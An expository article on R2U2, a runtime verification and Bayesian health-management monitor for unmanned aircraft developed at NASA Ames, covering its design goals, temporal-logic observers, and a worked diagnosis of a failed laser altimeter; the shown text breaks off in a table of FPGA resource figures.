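# The origins and design of R2U2, a runtime verification framework for unmanned aircraft

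## Where R2U2 came from and what it was required to do

R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) is a monitor for unmanned aircraft. During a flight, it checks data from the aircraft's sensors and software against formal rules and estimates which component has failed. A group centred on NASA's Ames Research Center in California developed it from 2013 onwards. R2U2 combines runtime verification, which checks a running system against a formal specification, with system health management (SHM), which detects, isolates and diagnoses faults in a system while it operates.

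Testing before flight cannot find every fault. In *Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management* (2013), Schumann, Rozier and colleagues gave two reasons: flight software is too large and complex to rid of all bugs, and aircraft meet conditions that nobody modelled. Their example was a group of six F-22 fighters flying to Okinawa in 2007. As the aircraft crossed the international date line, a dormant bug crashed several computers. The pilots lost navigation and the seemingly unrelated communications, and got back to Hawaii by following their tanker aircraft in good weather. An unmanned aircraft has no pilot to improvise. Its software has often had less scrutiny too, because developers of unmanned systems frequently need not follow DO-178C, the costly verification standard for software in commercial airliners.

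The designers of R2U2 wanted a monitor that stayed outside the flight software, because adding monitoring code to certified software can require re-certification. Certification is the process by which an authority accepts that flight software meets its safety standard. It applies to the software as submitted, so a later change can force the developer to repeat part of the process.

### The aircraft and its rules

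Their test case was the Swift, an all-electric unmanned aerial system (UAS), meaning an aircraft with no pilot on board and the equipment used to control it. NASA Ames developed it from a high-performance sailplane for full-scale flight tests. Its wingspan is 13 metres, although the tool overview *R2U2* (Rozier and Schumann, 2017) gives 13 feet, probably a unit error. The Swift carries a barometric altimeter, which derives altitude from air pressure; a laser altimeter, which measures height above the ground; an airspeed indicator; a GPS receiver; and a magnetometer. The sensors and software deliver new readings about 20 times a second or faster.

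The 2013 paper sorts the rules for the Swift into three types. Value checks test whether a reading stays within plausible limits. For example, the battery must not deliver more than 50 amperes for longer than 60 seconds, or it overheats. (These numbers are illustrative and do not describe the real Swift.) Relationships connect readings that may come from different subsystems. For example, GPS and barometric altitude should agree closely, and the airspeed of a flying aircraft must exceed its stall speed, below which the wings no longer hold it up. Flight rules, such as a deadline for reaching a given altitude after takeoff, come from aviation regulations or the mission. Many of these rules contain durations or deadlines, so a monitor that looks at one reading at a time cannot check them.

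### Three lines of earlier work

Thomas Reinbacher, who completed his doctorate in computer engineering at the Vienna University of Technology in 2013, contributed the work on hardware. *Runtime verification of embedded real-time systems* (Reinbacher, Függer and Brauer, 2013) presents observers, which are algorithms or circuits that read a stream of events and report whether a formula holds. The formulas are written in the past-time part of Metric Temporal Logic (MTL), a logic for statements about order in time whose operators can have numerical time limits. A typical formula requires that a system leaving its idle mode has received a message within the last 50 clock cycles. The observers ran on an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose logic circuits an engineer can configure after manufacture.

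The obvious circuit for such a formula is very large. Take the statement "φ₁ since φ₂" with a window from *a* to *b* clock ticks. It holds if φ₂ was true at some moment between *a* and *b* ticks ago and φ₁ has been true at every tick after that moment. A direct circuit stores the recent history of both formulas and tests every possible starting point, which takes 3*b* − 2*a* logic gates and 2*b* − 1 one-bit memory cells. For a window from 5 to 1,500 ticks that makes 4,490 gates and 2,999 cells. The signal must also pass through a chain of gates nearly *b* long, which lowers the speed at which the chip can run. Reinbacher and colleagues replaced the stored history with a short list of time stamps. They proved that after *n* ticks the list needs at most

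2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ · (2*b* − *a* + 2) / (2 + *b* − *a*) bits.

After a million ticks, the formula gives about 80 bits for the same window. A narrow window far in the past needs many more bits, but the saving for wide windows made monitoring on a small chip plausible.

Johann Schumann, who worked at NASA Ames for the contractor SGT, contributed the work on diagnosis. In *Bayesian Software Health Management for Aircraft Guidance, Navigation, and Control* (2011), Schumann, Mbaya and Mengshoel cited an engine explosion on a Qantas A380, after which the pilot had to sort through hundreds of diagnostic messages, some of them contradictory. They proposed combining such evidence in a Bayesian network, a graph of variables with probability tables, used to infer hidden causes from observations. Ole Mengshoel, of Carnegie Mellon University, had already worked on such networks for electrical power systems in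 aerospace vehicles, where a compiled network produced an answer in less than a millisecond.

The 2011 networks did not represent time. The team considered dynamic Bayesian networks, which model sequences of events, too complex to design and to run on board, so they handled everything involving time in a preprocessing step that computed values such as a moving average or the interval between two events. This step used a set of separate techniques and gave engineers no common language for stating rules about time.

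Temporal logic is such a language, and it was the speciality of Kristin Yvonne Rozier, then a research scientist at NASA. With Moshe Vardi she had studied satisfiability checking, which tests whether any behaviour could satisfy a formula and so exposes requirements that contradict themselves. With Yang Zhao she had specified and verified a coordination protocol for automated air traffic control. In that work she used formulas to check a design before anyone built it. A runtime monitor would let engineers check the same kind of formula during flight.

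### Papers, people and funding

Rozier and Schumann date the start of the collaboration to 2013 at NASA Ames. They describe a need for health management that "could really fly" because it respected certification rules, and a hunch that combining several kinds of reasoning would work better than using any one alone.

The first paper appeared in October 2013, at the annual conference of the Prognostics and Health Management Society. Its six authors were Schumann, Rozier, Reinbacher, Mengshoel, Timmy Mbaya and Corey Ippolito, who led the development of the Swift. It contains the three design goals but no name for the system. The team had not yet flown the system. Instead, they replayed recorded Swift data on the ground as if it were live.

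In 2014, Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann presented the observer algorithms, with proofs that they are correct, at TACAS, a conference on tools for building and analysing systems. They called the system "rt-R2U2", with "rt" for real-time. Later that year, Johannes Geist, Rozier and Schumann described how to put the observers and the Bayesian reasoner on a standard FPGA, again using recorded data from the Swift.

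*Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management* (Schumann, Rozier and colleagues, 2015) is a much extended journal version of the first paper, with the same title and the same six authors. It explains that the name comes from the requirements. Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier, in *R2U2* (2015), dropped the "rt" from the name and applied the monitor to attacks on a much smaller drone, NASA's DragonEye. Moosbrugger was first author of the longer version, also titled *R2U2* (Moosbrugger, Rozier and Schumann, 2017). In May 2015 NASA Ames also issued a 114-page technical memorandum by Rozier, Schumann and Ippolito, *Intelligent hardware-enabled sensor and software safety and health management for autonomous UAS*.

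Rozier is listed at NASA Ames on the 2013 paper, at the University of Cincinnati on the 2015 papers, and at Iowa State University on the 2017 papers. She had spent 14 years at NASA before joining Cincinnati. A NASA grant for software and system health management partly funded the 2013 work, and the Austrian research agency FFG paid for Reinbacher's share through a project called CEVTES. A 2014 NASA Seedling grant supported the first hardware implementation. That grant and an Austrian Josef Ressel Center supported the 2015 security paper.

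### The three goals

Unobtrusiveness means that the monitor must not alter crucial properties of the aircraft. The 2013 paper lists four: the monitor must not change the aircraft's behaviour (functionality), trigger re-certification of flight software or hardware (certifiability), interfere with timing guarantees (timing), or exceed the limits on size, weight, power or telemetry bandwidth (tolerances).

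This goal rules out software instrumentation, the usual method of runtime verification, in which a programmer or a tool inserts extra calls into the code to report events. Besides the threat to certification, Reinbacher and colleagues object that the added calls take time and memory, so a heavily loaded program may miss deadlines it met before. Instrumentation also captures only what the software can access, so it may not detect events in the hardware or mechanical parts. The tolerances also rule out most existing algorithms for checking rules about the future, which, according to the 2013 paper, needed powerful computers, far beyond what the Swift could carry.

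Responsiveness means that the monitor checks the safety requirements continuously and in real time, and detects any change in whether a requirement holds within a tight time limit known in advance. Usually answering quickly is not enough, because decisions that depend on the monitor's output, such as whether to make an emergency landing, need a guaranteed limit. R2U2's designers also rejected monitors that report only a requirement's final outcome, or only its failure, because they report nothing while a deadline approaches, when there may still be time to act.

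Realizability is the broadest of the goals. The monitor must connect to the aircraft's existing communication interfaces with read-only access and run on existing components without significant changes. Test engineers must be able to use it without deep knowledge of hardware design. They must also be able to update its rules and health models without a lengthy recompilation, during testing and after deployment. Rozier and Schumann add that the specification language must be expressive enough to state the requirements that matter.

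The team found past-time logic inadequate for writing flight rules. Earlier groups had favoured it because its monitors need few resources, and Reinbacher and colleagues had used it themselves. But a flight rule typically looks ahead, requiring the aircraft to do something within a set number of seconds after a command. An engineer could restate such a rule as a condition on the past and check it once the deadline has passed. The objection therefore has more to do with how naturally people can write the rules and how early they get an answer than with which violations a monitor can detect. The 2015 journal version keeps a past-time observer alongside the new future-time ones.

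A hardware monitor suits the other two goals well because it runs apart from the flight computer and its circuits can check many rules in parallel at every clock tick. But if each rule has its own circuit, a new rule requires logic synthesis, the translation of a circuit design into a configuration for the chip. Schumann and colleagues say this takes tens of minutes to hours, which may be too long for a test team with a second flight planned for the same day. An earlier FPGA design for Bayesian networks, by Kulesza and Tylman, also required a new synthesis for every change in the network. R2U2 avoids this by using general-purpose observer circuits that stay fixed on the chip. To add a rule, the engineer compiles it into a short binary program and loads it.

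The closest alternative to R2U2 was BusMOP, which also ran on an FPGA and read a data bus without slowing the system it monitored. Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier criticized it for handling only past-time logic and reporting only failures. They also considered it obtrusive because it executed arbitrary user-supplied code whenever a rule was broken. They classed reporting only failures as a realizability problem, whereas the 2013 paper had treated it as a lack of responsiveness, so the boundaries between the goals were evidently loose.

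One word in the name has also changed. The 2017 tool overview used "Responsive", but R2U2's *Overview*, part of the project's current documentation, expands the name as "Realizable, Reconfigurable, Unobtrusive Unit". Reconfigurability was part of realizability from the start, and Reinbacher and colleagues had made it one of the four requirements for their own observers.

### From signal to diagnosis

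At each time stamp, R2U2 reads new sensor and software values through its read-only connection. Filters smooth out noise, and threshold blocks turn the numbers into true-or-false statements, such as "the barometric altitude is at least 600 feet". Temporal observers then evaluate the rules over these statements. The observers work in pairs. The synchronous observer outputs true, false or maybe at every time stamp, while the asynchronous observer outputs only exact results, sometimes after a delay whose limit is known in advance. Their results enter the Bayesian network as evidence, along with other signals reduced to a few discrete levels, and the network computes the probability that each modelled component is healthy. R2U2 then outputs these results. A designer can also route a diagnosis back to the observers with a delay of one step, to check a rule such as "a diagnosed altimeter problem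 lasts at most five seconds".

Because the logic handles time, the network can handle uncertainty without storing earlier readings. Kulkarni and Schumann still used this division in 2025, in a system for diagnosing faults in an unmanned aircraft's electric powertrain.

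## Checking a takeoff rule with two observers

One flight rule for the Swift requires it to reach 600 feet within a time limit after the takeoff command. Schumann and colleagues give the limit as five minutes in one place and 40 seconds in another, so the number is only an example. With 40 seconds, the rule in temporal logic is

□((cmd == takeoff) → ◇[0,40s] (alt ≥ 600 ft))

The box stands for "always", the arrow for "implies" and the diamond for "eventually". In Metric Temporal Logic (MTL), each temporal operator has a window, counted in clock ticks from the present:

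- □[*a*,*b*] *p* ("always") holds now if *p* is true at every tick from *a* to *b* ticks ahead.
- ◇[*a*,*b*] *p* ("eventually") holds now if *p* is true at one or more of those ticks.
- *p* U[*a*,*b*] *q* ("until") holds now if *q* is true at some tick in the window and *p* is true at every tick from now until then.

The Swift's battery rule uses "until". The formula (I > 50 A) U[0,29s] (I ≤ 50 A) lets the current exceed 50 amperes only if it falls back within 29 seconds.

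Because the window moves with the clock, a formula has a separate truth value at every tick. At tick 100, ◇[3,8] *p* covers ticks 103 to 108. One tick later, it covers ticks 104 to 109.

The outer box ("always") operator in the takeoff rule has no time window. In ordinary linear temporal logic (LTL), it would cover an endless future, so we could never confirm it with data from a finite flight. We also could never use such data to refute an open-ended "eventually." Mission-time LTL avoids both problems by limiting every open-ended operator to the length of the mission.

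Even with these limits, a monitor cannot always decide a rule about the future immediately. Suppose the takeoff command arrives while the aircraft is on the runway. If the aircraft passes 600 feet after 25 seconds, the monitor can report then that the rule holds. If the aircraft stays below 600 feet for 40 seconds, the rule has failed. Until one of these happens, any verdict would be a guess, so R2U2 runs two observers for each rule.

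### Exact answers, sometimes late

Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann explained the asynchronous observer in 2014 with the formula □[0,5] (pitch ≥ 5°), which means that the aircraft's nose points up by at least 5 degrees now and for the next 5 ticks. The observer stores in a register the tick at which the pitch last rose to 5 degrees or more. If the pitch is now below 5 degrees, the observer outputs "false" with the current time stamp. If the pitch has been at least 5 degrees at this tick and the five before it, the observer outputs "true" with the time stamp of five ticks ago. Otherwise it outputs nothing.

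| Clock tick | Pitch at least 5°? | Output | Ticks settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | no | false, at each tick | 0, 1, 2 |
| 3 to 7 | yes | none | none |
| 8 | yes | true for 3 | 3 |
| 9, 10 | yes | true for 4, then true for 5 | 4, 5 |
| 11 | no | false for 11 | 6 to 11 |

The "false" at tick 11 settles the verdict for six ticks because the windows that start at ticks 6 to 11 all contain tick 11. By convention, each output covers every tick since the time stamp of the previous output. The observer therefore catches up in one step, and it never lags by more than 5 ticks, the upper end of the window.

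### An answer at every tick

The synchronous observer stores no history. It uses only the present readings and returns "maybe" when the answer depends on later ones. For an "always" whose window starts now, a false reading gives "false" and a true reading gives "maybe". For an "eventually", a true reading gives "true" and a false reading gives "maybe". When the observer combines results, "false and maybe" is false, and "true and maybe" is maybe.

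The 2014 example is □[0,5] (alt ≥ 600 ft) ∧ (pitch ≥ 5°), where ∧ means "and". It requires the aircraft to stay at 600 feet or higher for 5 ticks and to have a pitch of at least 5 degrees now. From tick 0 to tick 9 the aircraft is too low, so the output is false. At tick 10 both conditions hold, but the next five altitude readings haven't arrived yet, so the output is maybe. At tick 11 the pitch is too low, which makes the formula false regardless of altitude. The output is false again at tick 12, maybe at 13, false at 14 and maybe at 15.

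An asynchronous observer cannot report that this formula is true at tick 10 until tick 15, once the altitude has stayed high enough throughout. It outputs its results in time-stamp order, so it cannot output "false" for tick 11 before it has a result for tick 10. The synchronous observer outputs that "false" at least four ticks earlier.

The pair also reports success early. Schumann and colleagues give the example of ◇[3,2005] *p*, where *p* becomes true at tick 5. A monitor that reports only failures outputs nothing at tick 5 or at tick 2005. R2U2's asynchronous observer outputs "true" at tick 5, so the diagnostic network can use that result as evidence 2,000 ticks before the deadline.

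However, a "maybe" is the same whether a deadline is 39 seconds or one second away. To see how long a question has been open, a designer has to compare the current tick with the last tick the asynchronous observer settled.

### The takeoff rule on Swift data

Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann also ran the takeoff rule on data from the Swift. They compressed the timeline to 24 time stamps and set the limit at 10 stamps. At stamp 1 the synchronous observer returned "maybe". The aircraft did not reach 600 feet in the next 10 stamps, and at stamp 11 the asynchronous observer resolved the "maybe" to "false".

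The short limit was for the demonstration, so this result isn't evidence that the Swift climbed too slowly for the 40-second rule. It does show that waiting for certainty delays the verdict. With a 40-second limit, the monitor could not confirm a failed climb until the full 40 seconds had passed, which is about 800 ticks if it runs at the Swift's data rate of about 20 readings a second.

### From formula to circuit

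Take the formula

*s*₁ → (◇[0,10] *s*₂ ∨ ◇[0,100] *s*₃)

Whenever *s*₁ is true, *s*₂ must follow within 10 ticks or *s*₃ within 100. A compiler breaks the formula into a tree with seven nodes: three input signals, two "eventually" operators, one "or" and one "implies". Each node gets an observer that passes its results up the tree.

The synchronous side is cheap. Each observer needs at most 11 two-input logic gates, so the whole formula needs at most 77.

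The asynchronous side needs memory as well, because the two inputs of an "or" or an "implies" can arrive at different times. Each input therefore has a queue, whose length equals the longest possible delay of the other input:

- At the "or", a result from ◇[0,10] may have to wait 100 ticks for its partner, so its queue has 100 entries.
- A result from ◇[0,100] can arrive at once if *s*₃ is already true, and then it may have to wait 10 ticks. Its queue has 10 entries.
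- At the "implies", the value of *s*₁ is available immediately but may have to wait 100 ticks for the result of the "or". Its queue has 100 entries.
- The result of the "or" never waits for *s*₁, so its queue has length 0.

The 2014 paper proved a general limit on this memory:

(2 + ⌈log₂ *n*⌉) · (2 · *m* · *p*) bits.

Here *n* is the current time stamp, which takes ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ bits to store, and each entry needs 2 further bits. The number of two-input observers is *m*, and each has two queues. The longest delay that can build up along one path of the tree is *p*, and no queue needs more than *p* entries. In the example, *m* is 2 and *p* is 100, which allows for 400 entries, although the four queues total only 210. The FPGA version used 18-bit time stamps, enough for about 3.6 hours at 20 ticks a second. At 20 bits per entry, the bound is 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte.

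The time needed per tick grows in proportion to *d* · log₂ log₂ max(*p*, *n*), where *d* is the depth of the tree. The double logarithm comes from comparing and subtracting time stamps, which is mainly what the observers do. A time stamp has about log₂ *n* bits, and a circuit that handles them in parallel needs about log₂ log₂ *n* steps. The monitor therefore slows down when a rule is more deeply nested, but hardly at all when the mission is longer.

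To check a new rule, an engineer loads a program that specifies which outputs each observer block reads and the time window for each operator. To raise the takeoff limit from 40 to 60 seconds, the engineer changes only one number, provided the chip has enough queue memory.

Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann stressed that this flexibility comes from the modular observers, not the FPGA, and argued that the same design would work on a chip whose circuits cannot be changed after manufacture. Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues (2026), who worked outside the project, support this point in *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL*. They designed a monitor from standard cells, the ready-made gates of ordinary chips, and showed in simulation that users could load new formulas after manufacture. Their monitor uses one kind of unit that can be programmed for any operator, whereas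 the 2014 design has a fixed number of blocks for each operator.

Their monitor handles up to 16 input propositions and 16 operators, occupies 0.55 square millimetres and processes 1.25 billion events a second. That speed suits checking individual processor instructions. The windows extend to only 256 steps, so the 40-second takeoff rule, which spans 800 steps at 20 ticks a second, would need a larger version or a slower clock.

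### What later versions changed

R2U2 no longer uses the asynchronous algorithms of 2014. In 2020, Kempa, Zhang and colleagues rewrote all of the future-time algorithms because even the most compact configuration of R2U2 did not fit into the space left on a chip in Robonaut2's knee. They described the work in *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, and reported no wrong verdicts from the old algorithms.

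The main change was to let several observers read the same queue, so the compiler can merge parts that occur more than once in a set of rules. On 10,000 random formulas, merging removed 27% of the observers but only 4% of the queue entries. The worst-case bounds on memory and time stayed the same, since merging does not help a formula without repetition.

Kempa and colleagues also changed how queue lengths are calculated. A queue now needs the longest delay of the other input, minus the shortest delay of its own input, plus one entry. A negative difference counts as zero. For the worked formula, this gives queues of 101, 101, 11 and 1 entries, which saves nothing. But if an "or" joins two operators with the window [50,100], each queue shrinks from 100 entries to 51, because no result can arrive in the first 50 ticks.

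The new queues introduced errors. Aurandt, Jones and Rozier reported in 2025, in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, that the published read operation treated a queue as empty whenever its read and write positions coincided. In a queue with a single entry, such as the one for the "or" in the worked formula, they always coincide, so the operation never returned a result. Later releases fixed some of the errors, but version 3.0 still needed three extra entries per queue, where the theory required one, to hide the remaining fault.

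The 2020 paper included proofs for the operators but not for reading and writing the queues they depend on. Aurandt and colleagues found several errors in the implementation while constructing complete proofs by hand. They then translated R2U2 from C into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and used a verification tool to check the code of 25 operators against the conditions in the proofs.

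They also rewrote the "until" algorithm, which had given correct answers later than necessary because it waited for both inputs even when one was enough. For example, if *q* is false throughout the window, *p* U *q* is false regardless of *p*.

As of 2025 and 2026, R2U2 uses Mission-time LTL, now abbreviated MLTL, together with a past-time counterpart. Every window in MLTL has whole-number limits at both ends. Its "until" differs slightly from the MTL version defined above, because *p* has to hold only from the start of the window, not from the present. If *p* is false at the next tick, *p* U[3,8] *q* fails in MTL but may still hold in MLTL. The two versions agree when the window starts now, as in the battery rule, but an engineer copying other rules from one logic to the other has to check them.

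The current R2U2 documentation describes only time-stamped true and false verdicts, which the asynchronous observer produces. It does not include the synchronous observer's "maybe".

### When the rule is wrong

The proofs guarantee that an observer evaluates its formula correctly. They cannot guarantee that the formula expresses what the engineers meant.

Schumann and colleagues illustrate this with the rule that a flying aircraft must exceed its stall speed. Their formula treats the aircraft as flying whenever it is higher than the runway. If the airfield is on a hill and the aircraft flies through a nearby valley, that condition is false. An implication with a false condition counts as true, so the observers would output "true" even during a stall.

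The takeoff rule also has a gap, because "eventually" requires only one tick at 600 feet. A single faulty altimeter reading could therefore make the rule evaluate to true. Smoothing the altimeter signal reduces this risk. A stricter rule would require the aircraft to stay above 600 feet for a few seconds.

The paper's landing rule has a worse problem. After a landing command, the aircraft must touch down within 40 seconds if the radio link works, or go to a holding altitude within 20 seconds if the link is lost. The printed formula joins the two cases with "or":

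(link ok → landed in time) ∨ (link lost → holding in time)

If the rule is grouped as its layout suggests, it can never fail. The second implication is automatically true when the link works, because "link lost" is then false, and the first is automatically true when the link is lost. The two implications should be joined by "and" instead of "or".

Software can catch some of these mistakes. Kempa and colleagues used a solver to confirm that none of their rules for Robonaut2 was true in every possible case. The same check would catch the mistake in the landing rule, provided the engineer specifies that the link cannot be both working and lost. It would miss the mistake in the stall rule, which can be true or false but rests on a wrong assumption about the terrain.

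Recorded data can reveal mistakes of that second kind. The first rules for Robonaut2 followed experts' description of a fault in the knee's position sensors. When two sensors disagreed, the rules marked as faulty the one that also disagreed with the motor's encoder. A recording of a real fault then showed the encoder jumping to an impossible 998 radians. The team had implicitly assumed that the encoder's value would freeze. They rewrote the rules to detect sudden jumps, and the configuration grew from 17 instructions to 154 before the compiler merged repeated parts.

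R2U2's own notation added to the difficulty. In their 2022 paper *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification*, Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier gave the example of a rule that exactly one task may use a shared resource. Engineers had to spell out every combination of tasks, using signal names such as a0 and a1, and split the rule into three formulas, one for each possible outcome. The new language accepts meaningful names and an "exactly one of" operator, so an engineer who knows the aircraft but not the monitor has a better chance of spotting a mistake.

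## Diagnosing a failed laser altimeter

The laser altimeter temporarily failed during one of the Swift's test flights. In the recorded data, the barometric altimeter, pitch angle and vertical velocity all indicated a climb, while the laser altimeter indicated a descent. Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann replayed this recording in 2014 to see whether R2U2 would identify the faulty sensor.

A temporal rule can detect such a conflict but can't identify which sensor is faulty. One rule for the Swift requires the barometric altitude to rise whenever the vertical velocity stays positive for five seconds. If the rule is violated, the fault may lie in the barometric altimeter or in the inertial measurement unit, which senses the aircraft's motion and supplies the vertical velocity. The Swift had no duplicate altimeters whose readings could expose a faulty one, so the team had to compare different kinds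 of instruments, any of which could fail.

The monitor could not compare altitudes directly, because a barometric altimeter measures height above sea level, a laser altimeter measures height above the ground, and both signals are noisy. In *Runtime Analysis with R2U2* (2016), Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier explained that the monitor therefore reduces each reading to a trend. A filter smooths the altimeter signal and calculates its rate of change. A rate of zero or more counts as "up", and a negative rate counts as "down". The inertial signal is noisier, so its values close to zero count as "undetermined".

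### The network and its tables

In a Bayesian network, each variable is a node, and an arrow usually runs from a cause to its effect. The altimeter network has six nodes:

- One status node represents whether the aircraft is really climbing or descending, which no instrument measures with certainty.
- Two health nodes represent whether the laser altimeter and the barometric altimeter are healthy or bad.
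- Three sensor nodes receive the trends from the laser altimeter, the barometric altimeter and the inertial unit.

Arrows run from the status node to all three sensor nodes, and from each altimeter's health node to that altimeter's sensor node. The aircraft's movement and the altimeter's condition are thus both possible causes of an altimeter reading. For simplicity, Schumann and colleagues gave the inertial unit no health node.

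Each node has a table of probabilities. Three of the tables contain the probabilities before any reading arrives:

| Hidden variable | Starting probabilities |
|---|---|
| Movement of the aircraft | climbing 0.5, descending 0.5 |
| Laser altimeter | healthy 0.7, bad 0.3 |
| Barometric altimeter | healthy 0.9, bad 0.1 |

The team chose 0.7 for the laser because it was prone to errors, and 0.5 for climbing because they had no information on how often the aircraft climbs.

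Both altimeters use the same table for their readings. A healthy altimeter always shows the true trend, and a bad one is no better than a coin toss:

| Aircraft | Altimeter | Reads up | Reads down |
|---|---|---|---|
| climbing | healthy | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| climbing | bad | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| descending | healthy | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| descending | bad | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The table for the inertial unit allows for noise:

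| Aircraft | Reads up | Reads down | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| climbing | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| descending | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

### Working out which sensor failed

In the recorded failure, the barometric altimeter and inertial unit indicated a climb, while the laser altimeter indicated a descent. We find the probability of this combination by considering a climb and a descent separately.

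If the aircraft is climbing, the barometric altimeter reads up with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The laser reads down only if it is bad, which gives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The inertial unit reads up with probability 0.7. If the aircraft is descending, the corresponding values are 0.05, 0.85 and 0.1. Multiplying by the starting probability of 0.5 gives:

- climbing: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.049875
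- descending: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.002125

The sum, 0.052, is the probability of the evidence. The climb accounts for 96% of it.

A healthy laser altimeter could have reported a descent only if the aircraft was descending. The joint probability of a healthy laser and the observed readings is therefore 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.00175. Dividing this by 0.052, the total probability of the readings, gives a probability of about 0.034 that the laser is healthy, down from the initial 0.70. The same method gives a probability of 0.91 that the barometric altimeter is healthy, almost the same as its starting value.

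Other combinations of readings show how much the inertial unit contributes. All the values in this table are calculations from the printed tables:

| Barometric | Laser | Inertial | Laser healthy | Barometric healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | up | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| up | down | undetermined | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| up | down | up | 0.034 | 0.91 |
| up | down | down | 0.56 | 0.31 |

Without useful inertial evidence, the laser altimeter is still the sensor more likely to have failed, but only because its prior probability of being healthy was lower. An inertial reading of "up" makes this diagnosis much more certain, while a reading of "down" reverses it. That reversal is a risk because the network cannot represent a failed inertial unit.

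Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann reported that the laser's health fell from 70% to 8%, but the printed tables give about 3%. The laser is the probable fault with either figure.

The engineers attributed the failure to the aircraft flying above the laser's operating altitude. In that case, "bad" means only that the readings are unreliable. The network has no separate states for a broken altimeter and a working one that is out of range, although an out-of-range altimeter may recover once the aircraft descends.

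### Leaving time to the observers

At every clock tick, the network recalculates from the same tables, using only the current evidence. It needs no memory of earlier ticks because the filters and temporal observers have already handled durations and deadlines.

The alternative, a dynamic Bayesian network, repeats its variables for every time step. Schumann and colleagues argued that it would become extremely large over long periods, and that a smaller one would be much less accurate.

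The lack of memory suits a temporary failure, because the laser's health returns to 0.82 as soon as all three trends agree again. But it also means that evidence does not accumulate, so a laser that has failed ten times in a flight starts the next tick at 0.7, the same as one that has never failed.

A single noisy reading can also change the diagnosis for one tick. In level flight, an altimeter's reading barely changes, so noise can make the altitude appear to be rising or falling. Two healthy altimeters can then show opposite trends, and if the inertial reading is undetermined, the laser's estimated health drops to 0.19 even though the laser is working.

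Smoothing makes such conflicts rarer, and a temporal formula can require a signal to persist. The rule that compares vertical velocity with barometric altitude is

□(□[0,5s] (V_z > 0) → ◇[0,2s] (Δalt > 300 ft/min))

where V_z is the vertical velocity and Δalt is the rate at which the barometric altitude changes. A brief positive pulse in V_z does not trigger the rule, because the signal has to stay positive for five seconds, or about 100 readings. The price is a delay, since the monitor needs those five seconds to confirm that the condition holds.

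The effect of a persistence requirement depends on its position in the rule. In an example from Schumann and colleagues, the aircraft must climb within five seconds of pitching up. Only an uninterrupted climb of at least two seconds counts, so a bump from turbulence does not satisfy the rule. Persistence here keeps the monitor from missing a fault, whereas in the vertical velocity rule it prevents a false alarm.

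A "maybe" from a synchronous observer can also serve as evidence. The designer gives the sensor node a third state and assigns its probabilities. In the altimeter network, the inertial node's third state has a probability of 0.2 in both a climb and a descent, so it does not affect the result. (In 2013 Schumann and colleagues labelled this state "maybe", but it meant a vertical velocity near zero, not an open deadline.) If the designer chooses unequal probabilities instead, a "maybe" can affect the result. For example, if a weak engine makes a long wait for 600 feet more likely, a "maybe" from the takeoff rule could lower the engine's estimated health before the deadline expires.

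### Using a diagnosis in a rule

One flight rule uses a diagnosis that the network feeds back to the observers. It requires a working laser altimeter at low altitude:

□((barometric altitude < 1000 ft) → (P(laser healthy) > 0.8))

The threshold is just below the highest value the laser's health can reach. With the printed tables, that value is 0.82, even when all three sensors agree. If both altimeters read up but the inertial unit reads down, the laser's health is 0.77 and the rule fails. An engineer who changes a probability in the network may therefore have to change the thresholds in the rules too.

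The 2013 version of the rule was less strict. Schumann and colleagues put "eventually within ten seconds" in front of the health condition, so a short dip did not break the rule if the laser recovered in time.

Temporal rules can also supply the history that the network lacks. For example, a rule can require that battery health drop no more than three times within 120 seconds. After a fault diagnosis, the monitor can switch to a second set of rules with fewer mission goals and relaxed requirements.

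### From network to arithmetic circuit

The worked example took a few lines of arithmetic, but direct calculation is impractical for a large network because it requires adding up the probabilities of every combination of states that fits the evidence. The altimeter network has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 96 combinations, and each additional two-state node doubles the number.

In general form, the sum is

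*f* = Σ (∏ λ · ∏ θ)

Each θ is an entry from a probability table. Each λ is an indicator, equal to 1 if a state is consistent with the evidence and 0 otherwise. Before the flight, a compiler rearranges this sum so that common factors appear only once. The result is an arithmetic circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications. The same shortcut appears in the worked example, where 0.95, 0.15 and 0.7 were calculated separately and then multiplied.

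During flight, the monitor sets the indicators and goes through the circuit twice:

1. The upward pass runs from the inputs to the final addition and yields the probability of the evidence, which is 0.052 in the example.
2. The downward pass runs back to the inputs and calculates how strongly *f* depends on each indicator. In mathematical terms, it finds the partial derivatives.

The probability of a hidden state *x*, given evidence *e*, is then

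P(*x* | *e*) = (1 / P(*e*)) · ∂*f*/∂λₓ

For the state "laser healthy", the derivative is 0.00175, and dividing by 0.052 again gives 0.034. One downward pass provides the derivatives for all the health nodes. The circuit has a fixed size, so engineers can calculate in advance how long an evaluation will take. This predictability suited the goal of responsiveness.

### The µBayes unit

The team built a special processor, µBayes, for these circuits on the FPGA. Its computing blocks work in parallel. Each block takes up to four inputs and performs up to three additions or multiplications, arranged as a small tree. A program on a host computer divides the circuit among the blocks and writes their instructions. The blocks store intermediate results from the upward pass and reuse them in the downward pass, while a master unit calculates 1 / P(*e*).

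µBayes represents probabilities as 18-bit fixed-point numbers, because the multipliers on the chip accept at most 18 bits. Floating-point arithmetic would have needed much more hardware. The smallest step is 2⁻¹⁸, or about 0.000004. That is fine enough for the altimeter network, but a component with a one-in-a-million chance of failure would round to zero. Long products of small probabilities could also lose accuracy.

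Schumann and colleagues reported these figures for a version with seven computing blocks on an Altera Cyclone IV chip:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Logic elements | 25,719 (22.5% of the chip) |
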